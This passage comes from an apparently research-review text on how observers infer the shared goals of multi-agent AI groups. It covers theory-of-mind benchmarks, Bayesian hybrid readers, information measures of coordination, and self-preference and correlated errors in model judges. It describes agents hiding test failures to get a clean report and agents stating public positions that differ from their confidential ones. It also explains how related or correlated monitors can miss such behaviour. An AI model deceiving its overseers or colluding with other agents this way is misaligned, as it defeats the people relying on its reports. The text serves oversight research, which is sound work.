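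- Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video, and GPT-4o merges them with the text and fills in gaps.
- GPT-4o turns each answer option into a hypothesis with three parts: what the person believes about the objects, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants.
- For each hypothesis and each step, GPT-4o estimates how probable the person's actual action and words were, given everything that both people had done and said so far.
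- A program multiplies these probabilities and applies Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose someone has just put a potato in the fridge, and the hypothesis is that they want to hinder the other person's search for it. GPT-4o rates "I found a potato inside the fridge" as an unlikely thing for them to say. If they say it, the hypothesis becomes less probable.

LIMP scored 76.6%. Without the last two steps it scored 55.3%, and GPT-4o scored 53.2% when it received a correct list of the actions and answered directly. Misreading the videos was therefore a small part of GPT-4o's problem. Shi and colleagues suggest that a language model can write a lie for a character who wants to hinder someone much more easily than it can recognise that a character is lying. Gelpí and colleagues' single-agent system also relied on behaviour being easier to predict than to explain.

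Bayes' rule didn't help when the hypotheses were wrong. BIP-ALM, an earlier hybrid designed for one person at a time, scored 33.9% on the same questions, which is about chance. It cannot represent a wish to help or hinder, or a belief about someone else's goal.

LIMP also gets its hypotheses from the answer options. A survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), lists this as a key limitation of LIMP and similar systems, which researchers have tested only on multiple-choice questions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the language model propose hypotheses itself and choose which beliefs and goals to include in the model. The system starts with a simple model of the agent and adds to it as long as this improves a score:

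score = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers, so the score is highest when a simple model gives a confident answer. This saves computation, but it favors confident answers whether or not they are right. With A, B and C, a simple model that treats the group as one agent might give a confident answer immediately. The score would then not lead the system to add the variables it needs to detect that A wasn't involved.

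### Newer models on the same questions

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current language model can do. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report MuMA-ToM results for GPT-5.4, AutoToM and their own hybrid, PIP-ToM, in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Observer | Beliefs about objects | Helping or hindering | Beliefs about the other's goal | Average |
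|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 85.3 | 57.0 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 89.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 88.3 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 84.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 98.0 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

On this benchmark, GPT-5.4 prompted zero-shot scores higher than LIMP or AutoToM did with GPT-4o, and those hybrids were the best available a year or two earlier. Adding explicit structure to the same model still helps, but it helps the newer model less. PIP-ToM adds 29 points to GPT-4o's score and 9 to GPT-5.4's.

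PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each agent saw, heard, did and said. When it evaluates a claim about Jessica's beliefs or motives, it uses only Jessica's record, so Kevin's discovery that the cabinet has no magazine can't count as something she knew. It also matches evidence to the kind of claim, so it treats what Jessica said as evidence about her motives but not about where the magazine is. It scores how well the evidence fits each claim with a factor, Φ, which is above 1 for a good fit and below 1 for a poor one. It then multiplies the language model's likelihood, L, by Φ and caps the result at 1.

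This addresses a problem for any observer of a group, since the transcript usually contains more than any one agent knew. But the researchers set the factors and the sorting rules in advance, for question types they already knew. The results with small models suggest that much of PIP-ToM's accuracy comes from these rules. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.3% when asked directly, 37.8% inside AutoToM and 85.1% inside PIP-ToM. AutoToM's Bayesian inference lowered the weak model's score, presumably because the model's likelihoods were poor. PIP-ToM's rules might not work as well on a software team's log, where nobody has sorted the possible questions into types.

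Single scores also warrant caution, because a change in the set-up or the version of the model can shift them by more than the 9 points that separate GPT-5.4 from PIP-ToM. GPT-4o, for example, scored 50.6% in Shi and colleagues' test and 63.6% in this one. Newer models may also have seen the benchmark during training.

Liao and colleagues also used MMToM-QA, the benchmark about one person moving around a home. GPT-5.4 answered 98.0% of the belief questions correctly but only 49.7% of the goal questions. PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 got 91.3% of the goal questions right. It seems odd that GPT-5.4 can tell whether Jessica is hindering Kevin but not what a lone person is looking for. One possible reason is that many of the two-person scenes contain conversation, which is more familiar to a language model than a list of opened cupboards. If so, zero-shot language models may do better on group transcripts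 than the single-agent tests suggest, at least where the messages are informative.

### Following a team through a conversation

Each household question follows a short episode and has three possible answers. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) sets a more open task, using recordings of pairs of people on a search exercise. The searcher walks around a building looking for coloured boxes, while the director gives instructions by audio from a partly wrong map. After every utterance, the observer has to write down what each person believes, is committed to doing and wants to achieve.

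Three language models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small model Gemma) did this from transcripts of six conversations, with 1,142 utterances in total. Two people did the same from the dialogue alone and agreed on a joint version. The reference came from two people who also had video from the searcher's head-mounted camera and a view of the director's map. A language model then compared each set of notes with the reference and listed the discrepancies.

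The raw counts seem to put people in the middle. The judges found about 1.1 discrepancies per utterance for o3-mini and for Gemma, 1.4 for the people without video, and 3.0 for Claude. But o3-mini, Gemma and Claude each judged their own notes, and Claude judged the people's. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' work by hand for one conversation, with these results:

| Notes written by | Judge | Discrepancies checked | Correct |
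|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | o3-mini | 177 | 155 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 186 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 |
| People without video | Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 98 |

Almost half of the errors that Claude attributed to people weren't errors. Without the false alarms, people made the fewest mistakes in this conversation, although they were level with Gemma and slightly behind o3-mini in the raw counts.

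The check covered only the discrepancies that the judges reported, and Gemma probably missed a lot. Its own notes supposedly left out only one update across all six conversations, while the people's notes left out 383. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz take this as a sign that Gemma writes its notes differently and commits itself more often. It is at least as likely that Gemma is bad at noticing what its notes leave out. Because every model grades itself, the design can't separate these explanations. A model may also favor its own output.

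The scoring categories cause another problem. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz define a "belief contradiction" as a case where the searcher and the director hold opposing beliefs at once. About 60% of the discrepancies in the people's notes were of this type. But teammates often do disagree about the facts, especially when one of them has a bad map, and a good observer should record the disagreement. A judge that applied the definition literally would count that record as a mistake.

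The most believable difference between people and models is how much they invent. The judges flagged 233 unsupported beliefs in the people's notes, 446 in Gemma's, 645 in o3-mini's and 1,510 in Claude's. An unsupported belief sounds plausible, but the reference neither confirms nor contradicts it. One example is a note that the searcher's goal is now to follow the director's instructions, when nothing in the record shows a new goal. Inventing beliefs like this would be a serious fault in a reader of agent transcripts, where an unsupported claim such as "B and C agreed to hide the failures" might sound just as plausible.

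The video shows which room the searcher was in, but somebody still had to infer what the searcher believed and wanted. The reference answers are therefore close to the truth for locations, but only a better-informed human judgment for goals.

### Asking the agents in private

Some researchers do without a reader by changing the conditions and measuring what the agents do differently. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on the same language model spend five rounds discussing whether to promote someone, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Before each public message, the agent gave a confidential answer that the other agent would never see. The message and the answer each began with one of two fixed positions, so a program could check whether they matched.

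Neither agent was told to agree, persuade or win. In some runs, though, the background gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, who might have sponsored its career or might soon influence its funding. In those runs, the agent's public and confidential positions differed 39.9% of the time, compared with 2.8% without extra background. Background that supported the agent's existing position lowered the rate to 0.5%, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase. The other agent, which was under no such pressure, gave different public and confidential answers less than 1% of the time.

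The rate varied a lot between the ten models. With background about a past favour or similar history, it was 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60.0% for GPT-5.4 and 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues call this pattern latent objective emergence, meaning that a social concern nobody stated as a goal starts to shape what the agent says. The confidential answer is another output for a different audience, and they don't claim that it reveals what the agent really believes. A mismatch between the public and confidential answers shows that the audience made a difference, but it doesn't identify the objective, because loyalty, fear of retaliation or a habit of politeness could each produce it. Where a motive does appear, it comes from the agent's own account. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum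 and honor my sponsor's influence".

When two agents came to agree publicly in these debates, their confidential answers show that in many cases one was only going along with the other. Public agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a shared aim than it looks, and a zero-shot reader with only the public messages would have to guess whether both agents really agreed.

The method needs access to the agents while they are running, so it can't be used on a finished log. It also concerns what one agent wants from another, rather than a goal they share.

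### Measuring coordination as information

Another approach uses only the record of what agents did, and asks whether their actions taken together predict something that no individual agent's actions would. The tool for this is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe how to divide the information that two agents carry about an outcome into four parts:

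total information = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Suppose two agents, A and B, each set a switch up or down at random, and a light comes on if exactly one switch is up. Either switch alone gives no information about the light, but both together determine whether it is on. They therefore provide one bit of information, all of it synergistic. If the light instead follows A's switch, the bit is unique to A. If both agents copy the same coin toss and the light shows the toss, either switch is enough to determine the light, so the bit is redundant.

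*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If every agent responds to "too high" by lowering its guess, the sum drops too far, and it can swing back and forth without ever reaching the target. The group does better if some agents change their guesses and others keep theirs.

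Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

One of Riedl's measures takes the group's error (the sum minus the target) and asks how well it predicts the error in the next round. It then subtracts what each agent's guess predicts when taken alone:

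score = I(error now; next error) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; next error)

Here I is mutual information, and a positive score indicates synergy. The average score was positive in all three conditions, including the plain one, where the groups were hardly coordinating, so this kind of synergy is not by itself a sign of teamwork. A different measure, the information that three agents' guesses jointly carry about the next error, was close to zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive only when agents were instructed to think about each other.

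To rule out coincidence, Riedl repeated the calculations on scrambled versions of the data. One version shifts each agent's sequence of guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own habits but breaks any alignment with the others. This is the experiment's closest test of "jointly" against "separately", because it shows what the record would look like if the ten agents kept their habits but acted independently.

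All ten agents react to the same "too high" or "too low", much as Searle's people in the park all run to the shelter because it rains. Shifting the agents' guesses in time also breaks this common influence, which weakens the comparison. Riedl concludes that the agents in the third condition were mostly aligning with the group signal rather than forming specific links with one another, and three agents together predicted no more than the best pair among them. These measures can't determine whether that amounts to a joint effort.

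They also work much better on collections of groups than on one group. On the synergy score, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The evidence for synergy comes from combining hundreds of groups. Someone investigating a single incident has one group and one log, which is usually text rather than a table of numbers. Riedl and Rosas say the full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more agents, which is why Riedl looked at pairs and triplets.

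Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so the groups that looked best coordinated weren't clearly better at the game. However, Riedl found that groups with both more redundancy and more synergy were more likely to succeed, although neither alone predicted success. This fits the intuition that team members need to share a goal while making different contributions.

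### Why these measures don't name a goal

The information in the guessing game is about the group's error, an outcome Riedl chose because he had set the task. One of his other tests predicts the agents' own next guesses, so it doesn't require choosing an outcome. But that test shows only that the agents' behaviour is linked, not what purpose the link serves.

An observer who doesn't know the group's task could test several outcomes to see which one the agents' actions predict best. This would identify an outcome the group affects, but the group may not intend it.

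It also wouldn't separate goals that lead to the same measurable result. In the software example, the obvious outcome to choose is the number of failing tests. The actions of A, B and C predict that number very well whether they want to repair the program or only want a clean report. The observer could measure something else, such as whether the program now handles dates correctly. But to choose that measure, the observer must already have thought of "repair" and "clean report" as separate possible goals, and measuring an outcome was supposed to make that step unnecessary.

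Measures like these could still be a useful check on a language model that reads transcripts. The model would propose a candidate goal, and the measure would test whether the agents' behaviour was linked at all. If the model reports a joint plan but the agents' actions look the same after scrambling, the claim of coordination needs other support, such as messages in which the agents agree on the plan.

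### How the designs compare

The table sets out what each experiment can test.

| Work | Observed agents | Language models? | Candidate goals | Is the right answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | A human and a robot in a maze | No, scripted | Four, listed | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Two simulated people | In part, combined with a planner | Three options, listed | Yes, from the simulation |
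| Kowalyshyn and Scheutz | Two people | No | Not listed | Only as judged by people with video |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | Two debaters | Yes | None inferred | No, the agents had roles but no stated goal |
| Riedl | Ten guessers | Yes | None inferred | Yes, the researcher set the task |

None of these experiments tests whether a zero-shot reader can identify a joint goal planted in language-model agents. The experiments that required an observer to infer goals used pairs of people or simulated characters. No observer had to infer goals in the experiments where every agent was a language model. Evidence about inferring the goals of a group of AI agents therefore has to come from combining results that differ in several ways at once.

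The number of agents matters because two agents can only be on the same team or not. Shum and colleagues designed their team hierarchies for the harder case in which some agents cooperate and others don't, but their hunters weren't language models either. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's pairs were all cooperating, as were Ying and colleagues' human and robot, so neither experiment could test whether an observer would wrongly report a joint goal. MuMA-ToM comes closer to testing this because its possible answers include indifference to the other person's goals.

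Riedl's guessing game could fill much of the gap with few changes. In half of the groups, all ten agents would try to hit a shared target with the sum of their guesses, as before. In the other half, the experimenter would privately give each agent its own number to settle on, choosing numbers that add up to the same target. Both kinds of group would hear "too high" or "too low" after each round and could end on the same sum. A reader would get the guesses and feedback and have to say whether the agents shared a goal or each had its own.

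A reader that looks only at the final sum would give the same answer for both groups. The groups differ in how their agents respond to feedback, because an agent with a private number has no reason to change its guess when the group's sum is too high. An explicit observer could learn those response probabilities from other groups with known goals and apply Bayes' rule. Both methods would then use the same record and be judged against the same right answer. If the agents could also send messages, and some were told to claim a shared target they don't have, the experiment would test whether the reader relies on what the agents do or what they write.

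## Measurements of judge bias: when the reader shares a base model with the agents

A zero-shot reader may run on the same base model as the agents it observes. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read transcripts that included some of its own. A related reader could do worse than an unrelated one because it shares the agents' habits, or better because its training has in effect taught it what those habits are.

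### The circularity argument

The case against related readers runs as follows:

1. Training gives a base model habits of wording. Agents made from it may write "we're aligned on the plan" in all sorts of situations, including some where nobody has a plan.
2. The reader comes from the same training, so it has learned the same links between words and situations.
3. When someone asks the reader what the group wants, it favours the account that makes the messages sound natural. This is roughly the account that would have led it to write the same words.
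4. It would therefore find that goal plausible whether or not the agents had it.
5. Its verdict mostly repeats what the agents' wording suggested, so it is a poor check on that wording.

The argument depends on the third step, which is a claim about how language models interpret text and could be false. It doesn't assume that the reader recognises or protects agents that share its base model.

### Why a related reader might do better

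An inverse planner needs an accurate model of the agents, and a reader that shares their base model may be the most accurate model available.

Suppose that agents with a joint goal write "we're aligned on the plan" in 60% of transcripts, and that agents without one write it in 50%, as polite filler. The phrase is then very weak evidence, and should raise the probability of a joint goal only from 50% to 55%. Now take a reader from another model family, whose own agents would write the phrase 60% of the time with a joint goal and 5% without. If this reader assumes that all agents write this way, its estimate rises from 50% to 92%, so it raises a false alarm that a reader sharing the agents' base model could avoid.

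This is a good reply, but it assumes that the reader uses what it has learned about the agents. Gelpí and colleagues found that GPT-4o could estimate how a person with a given preference would act, but did badly when asked for the preference directly. A related reader might similarly give the correct 50% when asked how often such agents write the phrase without a joint goal, then ignore that figure when asked for the group's goal. The reply therefore supports using a related model to supply likelihoods in a hybrid observer more than using one as a zero-shot reader. Further training can also change how an agent writes, so a shared base model doesn't guarantee that the reader's estimates are right.

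### Accuracy and independence

Sharing a base model with the agents could make a reader more accurate but less independent, meaning its mistakes would be more correlated with the agents' habits and with other readers' mistakes.

In an invented example, a reader detects a joint goal in 90% of the groups that have one. It also reports a joint goal in some groups that have none, and the share of those groups is its false-alarm rate. With even prior odds, the probability that a reported joint goal is real is

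detection rate / (detection rate + false-alarm rate)

If half the groups have a joint goal and the judge detects 90% of them, a 10% false-alarm rate means that 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, of the groups it flags have a joint goal. If shared habits raise the false-alarm rate to 40%, the share falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation when only one group in ten has a joint goal.

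| Reader | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Report is right, even odds | Report is right, one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Related, misled by shared habits | 90% | 40% | 69% | 20% |
| The same, but it never misses a joint goal | 100% | 40% | 71% | 22% |
| Related, helped by knowing the agents | 90% | 5% | 95% | 67% |

Perfect detection hardly makes up for the false alarms, and an overall accuracy score can hide them. On a test where nine in ten groups have a joint goal, the reader with 10% false alarms scores 90% and the one with 40% scores 87%. If every group in the test is cooperating, as in Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's recordings, both score 90%.

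No published experiment measures these rates for related and unrelated readers. The closest evidence comes from language models used as judges, which score or rank the output of other models.

### Self-preference and familiar text

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own output more highly than the output deserves. In an early measurement, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025), eight older models picked the better answer in pairs that people had already compared and that included one of the model's own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Three of the eight models underrated their own answers.

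The gap for GPT-4 probably overstates its bias. People preferred its answer in 88% of these pairs, so the other 12% likely include many close calls and some mistakes by the human raters. Even an unbiased judge would disagree with people more often on that 12%.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them, and this explanation matters more for the circularity argument. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model. The judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For four of six models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. If familiarity is the cause, replacing a judge with a sibling model won't remove the bias, because the text will probably be familiar to the sibling too.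 But they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the explanation is untested for the model with the largest gap.

### Correcting for quality

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using questions with verifiable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Models that answered more accurately were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

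Both figures are what you would expect from a judge that compares each answer with the one it would give. This method is usually sensible, but it fails when the judge would make the same mistake. A reader that shares the agents' base model may fail for the same reason if it would have misunderstood the task as they did.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that such figures lack a baseline. A judge that got a problem wrong is likely to be unsure about it, and may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with an equally bad one from another model, and measured how much more often the judge chose its own. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative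 one.

Their results for one family on a set of open-ended requests show the effect of the correction. The middle column gives each judge's average probability of choosing its own inferior answer, and the last column gives that probability minus the baseline.

| Judge | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
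| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model performed at about chance level. The larger models chose the worse answer less often, but a larger share of their errors favoured their own answers.

This seems to contradict *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found less bias in larger models. The study compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of three strong models from other families. The 8B version of Llama 3.1 overrated its own answers by 21.6 percentage points and the 70B version by 0.4. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated itself in one pairing, giving its answers a win rate of 52.3% when the majority gave them 54.5%. But these figures average over all questions, while Roytburg and colleagues count only those where the judge's answer was worse. A strong model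 that rarely writes the worse answer can show little bias on average, even if it favors its own answer when that answer is worse.

Comparisons with human ratings also give mixed results. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people rate 5,364 answers from nine models and estimated how far each model's scores for its own answers exceeded what the human ratings would predict. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and judges from both families also overrated other models in their own family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B significantly underrated its own answers. The biases were small, around 0.02, while average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

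The evidence conflicts on whether asking the judge to reason first reduces bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced judges' tendency to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit when they applied their baseline. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' test, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B overrated itself by 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version.

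Changing the style of the answers looks more promising. When a third model rewrote both sets of answers in the same lively style, the 8B Llama model's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording, and agents' messages are easy to rewrite in the same way.

### Judges from the same family

A reader will more often come from the same model family as the agents than be the same model. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated this case in *Who Judges Matters*, using four families of open models. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own output.

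Each comparison splits one point between two answers. An answer gets the whole point if the judge picks it in both orders and half a point if the judge's choice changes with the order. The table gives the average share as a percentage.

| Family | Its own judge gives it | The other three judges give it | Its own judge gives other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 46.0 |
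| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 48.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 50.1 |

Comparing the first column with the second keeps the answers fixed and changes only the judge. All four families score higher with their own judge, by 3.4 points for Llama, 8.4 for Gemma, and 6.7 on average. The more obvious comparison, between the first column and the last, is misleading because the answers also differ in quality. It makes the Qwen judge look very biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge look perfectly fair. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so a fair judge would have preferred Qwen's and marked Yi's down.

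Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, a judge assigned each word fragment a probability of about 50% when the answer came from its own model family, compared with 25% when it came from another. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%. They treat the drop as descriptive, not as the share of the effect that predictability causes, because something else, such as a quality the judge values, could make the text both predictable and highly rated.

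The order of the answers also had a large effect. Judges named a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Random inconsistency alone can't produce a rate this high, because if a judge independently picks a given answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge changed its verdict in 78.8% of cases, so position must often have determined its choice. An experimenter measuring how a shared family affects goal attribution will also have to vary the order of the candidate goals.

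Self-preference also appears in much newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight judges showed this bias. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 positions.

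The same models also ranked conversations in which each had played a doctor talking to a simulated patient. These look more like transcripts, and the bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions. It didn't clearly change as the visible conversation grew from two turns to eight, but agent logs can run to hundreds of steps, so this is weak evidence about long records. The measure compares judges with one another and not with clinicians, so it can't show which judge ranked an answer correctly.

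A judge's bias in one experiment does not reliably predict its bias in another. GPT-4o overrated itself in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports relatively low self-preference for it. That paper tests judges that handle both images and text. In nine of its twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favored the related model.

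### From quality ratings to goals

All of these studies measure quality ratings or judgments of test answers, and none has a model infer what a group of agents wants. This matters because a judge comparing answers can prefer its own answer, while a reader of transcripts has only competing interpretations of someone else's behaviour.

It is unclear which way a bias would push the reader. Familiar wording might make a story about a shared plan more convincing and raise the false-alarm rate, as the circularity argument predicts. A judge that is lenient towards agents that share its base model might instead accept the innocent explanation, "repair", when the evidence favours "clean report".

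*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on risks to children, offers some evidence for the second possibility. Its judges decide whether a model's response is unacceptable, which resembles raising an alarm more than ranking two essays does. Across 7,489 verdicts, judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable, after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model misbehaved. The effect was too small to change which models ranked as safest.

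Leniency of this kind would make a report of no joint goal less reliable. If a group is as likely as not to have a joint goal, and the reader has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, a report of no joint goal leaves a 10% chance that there is one. If leniency towards agents that share the reader's base model lowers the detection rate to 60% and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, that chance rises to 31%.

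### Mistakes that coincide

Replacing a reader related to the agents with one from another company restores independence only if models from different companies make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much they do. Two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway, so any measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

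similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

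Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Differences in accuracy explained only part of this, since a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

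Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models agreed on their errors more often if they came from the same company, but on the first leaderboard the difference was only about two percentage points. Most of the overlap also appeared between models from different companies, so switching to another company's model may provide less independence than one would hope.

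### How much several readers are worth

An investigator could also give the same transcript to several readers and combine their answers. Suppose that k readers each estimate the probability of a joint goal, that their errors are equally large, and that any two readers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average from this many independent readers:

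effective readers = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five readers count as five if they are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, they count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more readers barely helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

The 60% agreement rate on the leaderboard measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not equivalent to a ρ of 0.6, because ρ describes how their errors vary together over all cases. Kim and colleagues report something closer to ρ for another task, in which twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' errors, measured as differences from human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65 for typical pairs of models from different companies. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because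 an odd human rating makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

The formula applies to averages, but shared mistakes limit unanimous verdicts in much the same way. Suppose each reader has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. If their errors were independent, five reports of a joint goal would turn even odds into odds of 59,049 to 1. Now suppose that 6.25% of groups without a joint goal produce a transcript that misleads every reader, and that the remaining false alarms are independent. The false alarms of any two readers then have a correlation of 0.6. Starting from even odds, the probability of a joint goal can't exceed 94% however many readers report one, because they would all report one for the misleading transcripts too.

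Some of this correlation would remain even if the readers had nothing in common, because agents that lied consistently in a log would mislead five unrelated readers, or five people, in the same way. Choosing a more varied set of readers reduces only the mistakes that come from the readers.

### Crossing agent families with reader families

An experimenter could test the circularity argument directly by planting goals in groups of agents from several model families and having a reader from each family read every transcript. Four families would give sixteen combinations, four of which would have a reader and agents from the same family.

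Agents from each family would work on the same tasks. Some groups would have a planted joint goal, to measure detection. To measure false alarms, members of other groups would privately get either the same goal or separate harmless instructions that add up to an apparent plan.

The analysis is slightly harder than in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. Their judges had one point to divide, so no judge could be generous to everybody. A reader of transcripts can report joint goals everywhere. Suppose that two families, X and Y, produce these false-alarm rates:

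| | Agents from X | Agents from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reader from X | 40% | 20% |
| Reader from Y | 25% | 15% |

Reader X raises 20 points more false alarms about X's agents, which share its base model, than about Y's agents. Reader Y also raises 10 points more about X's agents, so those agents may just be chatty. Subtracting that difference leaves 10 points that come from the pairing of readers and agents. Comparing the two readers only on X's agents would give 15 points, which is too high because reader X also raises 5 points more than reader Y about Y's agents. With only two families, nobody could tell which reader was responsible for the 10 points, so the experiment needs at least three.

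The false-alarm and detection rates have to be read together:

| With related agents, the reader has | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More false alarms, similar detection | Shared habits mislead it, as the circularity argument claims |
| Fewer false alarms, similar or better detection | It benefits from knowing how the agents behave |
| More of both | It is readier to report a joint goal, and may be no better at telling the groups apart |
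| Less of both | It is lenient towards its relatives |

A second version could test whether wording causes the difference between related and unrelated readers. A model from a fifth family would rewrite all the messages in one style, leaving their content, their timing and the agents' actions unchanged. The difference should shrink if it came from familiar phrases, but most of it should remain if it came from related readers being better able to predict how the agents plan.

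A third version would test the reply by having each reader supply the likelihoods for a hybrid observer instead of naming the goal. If related readers did better than unrelated ones at this task but worse when asked for the goal directly, that would show they have knowledge of the agents that they fail to use when answering the direct question.

Model families are not always clearly separate. One of the reasoning models Chen, Wei and colleagues tested has a Llama base and further training derived from DeepSeek-R1, so it could count as a relative of both. Recording how predictable each transcript is to each reader, as Awuni and colleagues did for answers, would measure relatedness without relying on family labels.

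The number of transcripts needed depends on the size of the effect. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 40% false-alarm rate from a 10% one would take about 30 groups without a joint goal for each combination. Telling 15% from 10% would take nearly 700, and separating the effect of the pairing from the general habits of readers and agents would take more. A small experiment could therefore easily miss an effect like the 6.7 points in Awuni and colleagues' data, and a null result from a few dozen transcripts would rule out only a large effect.

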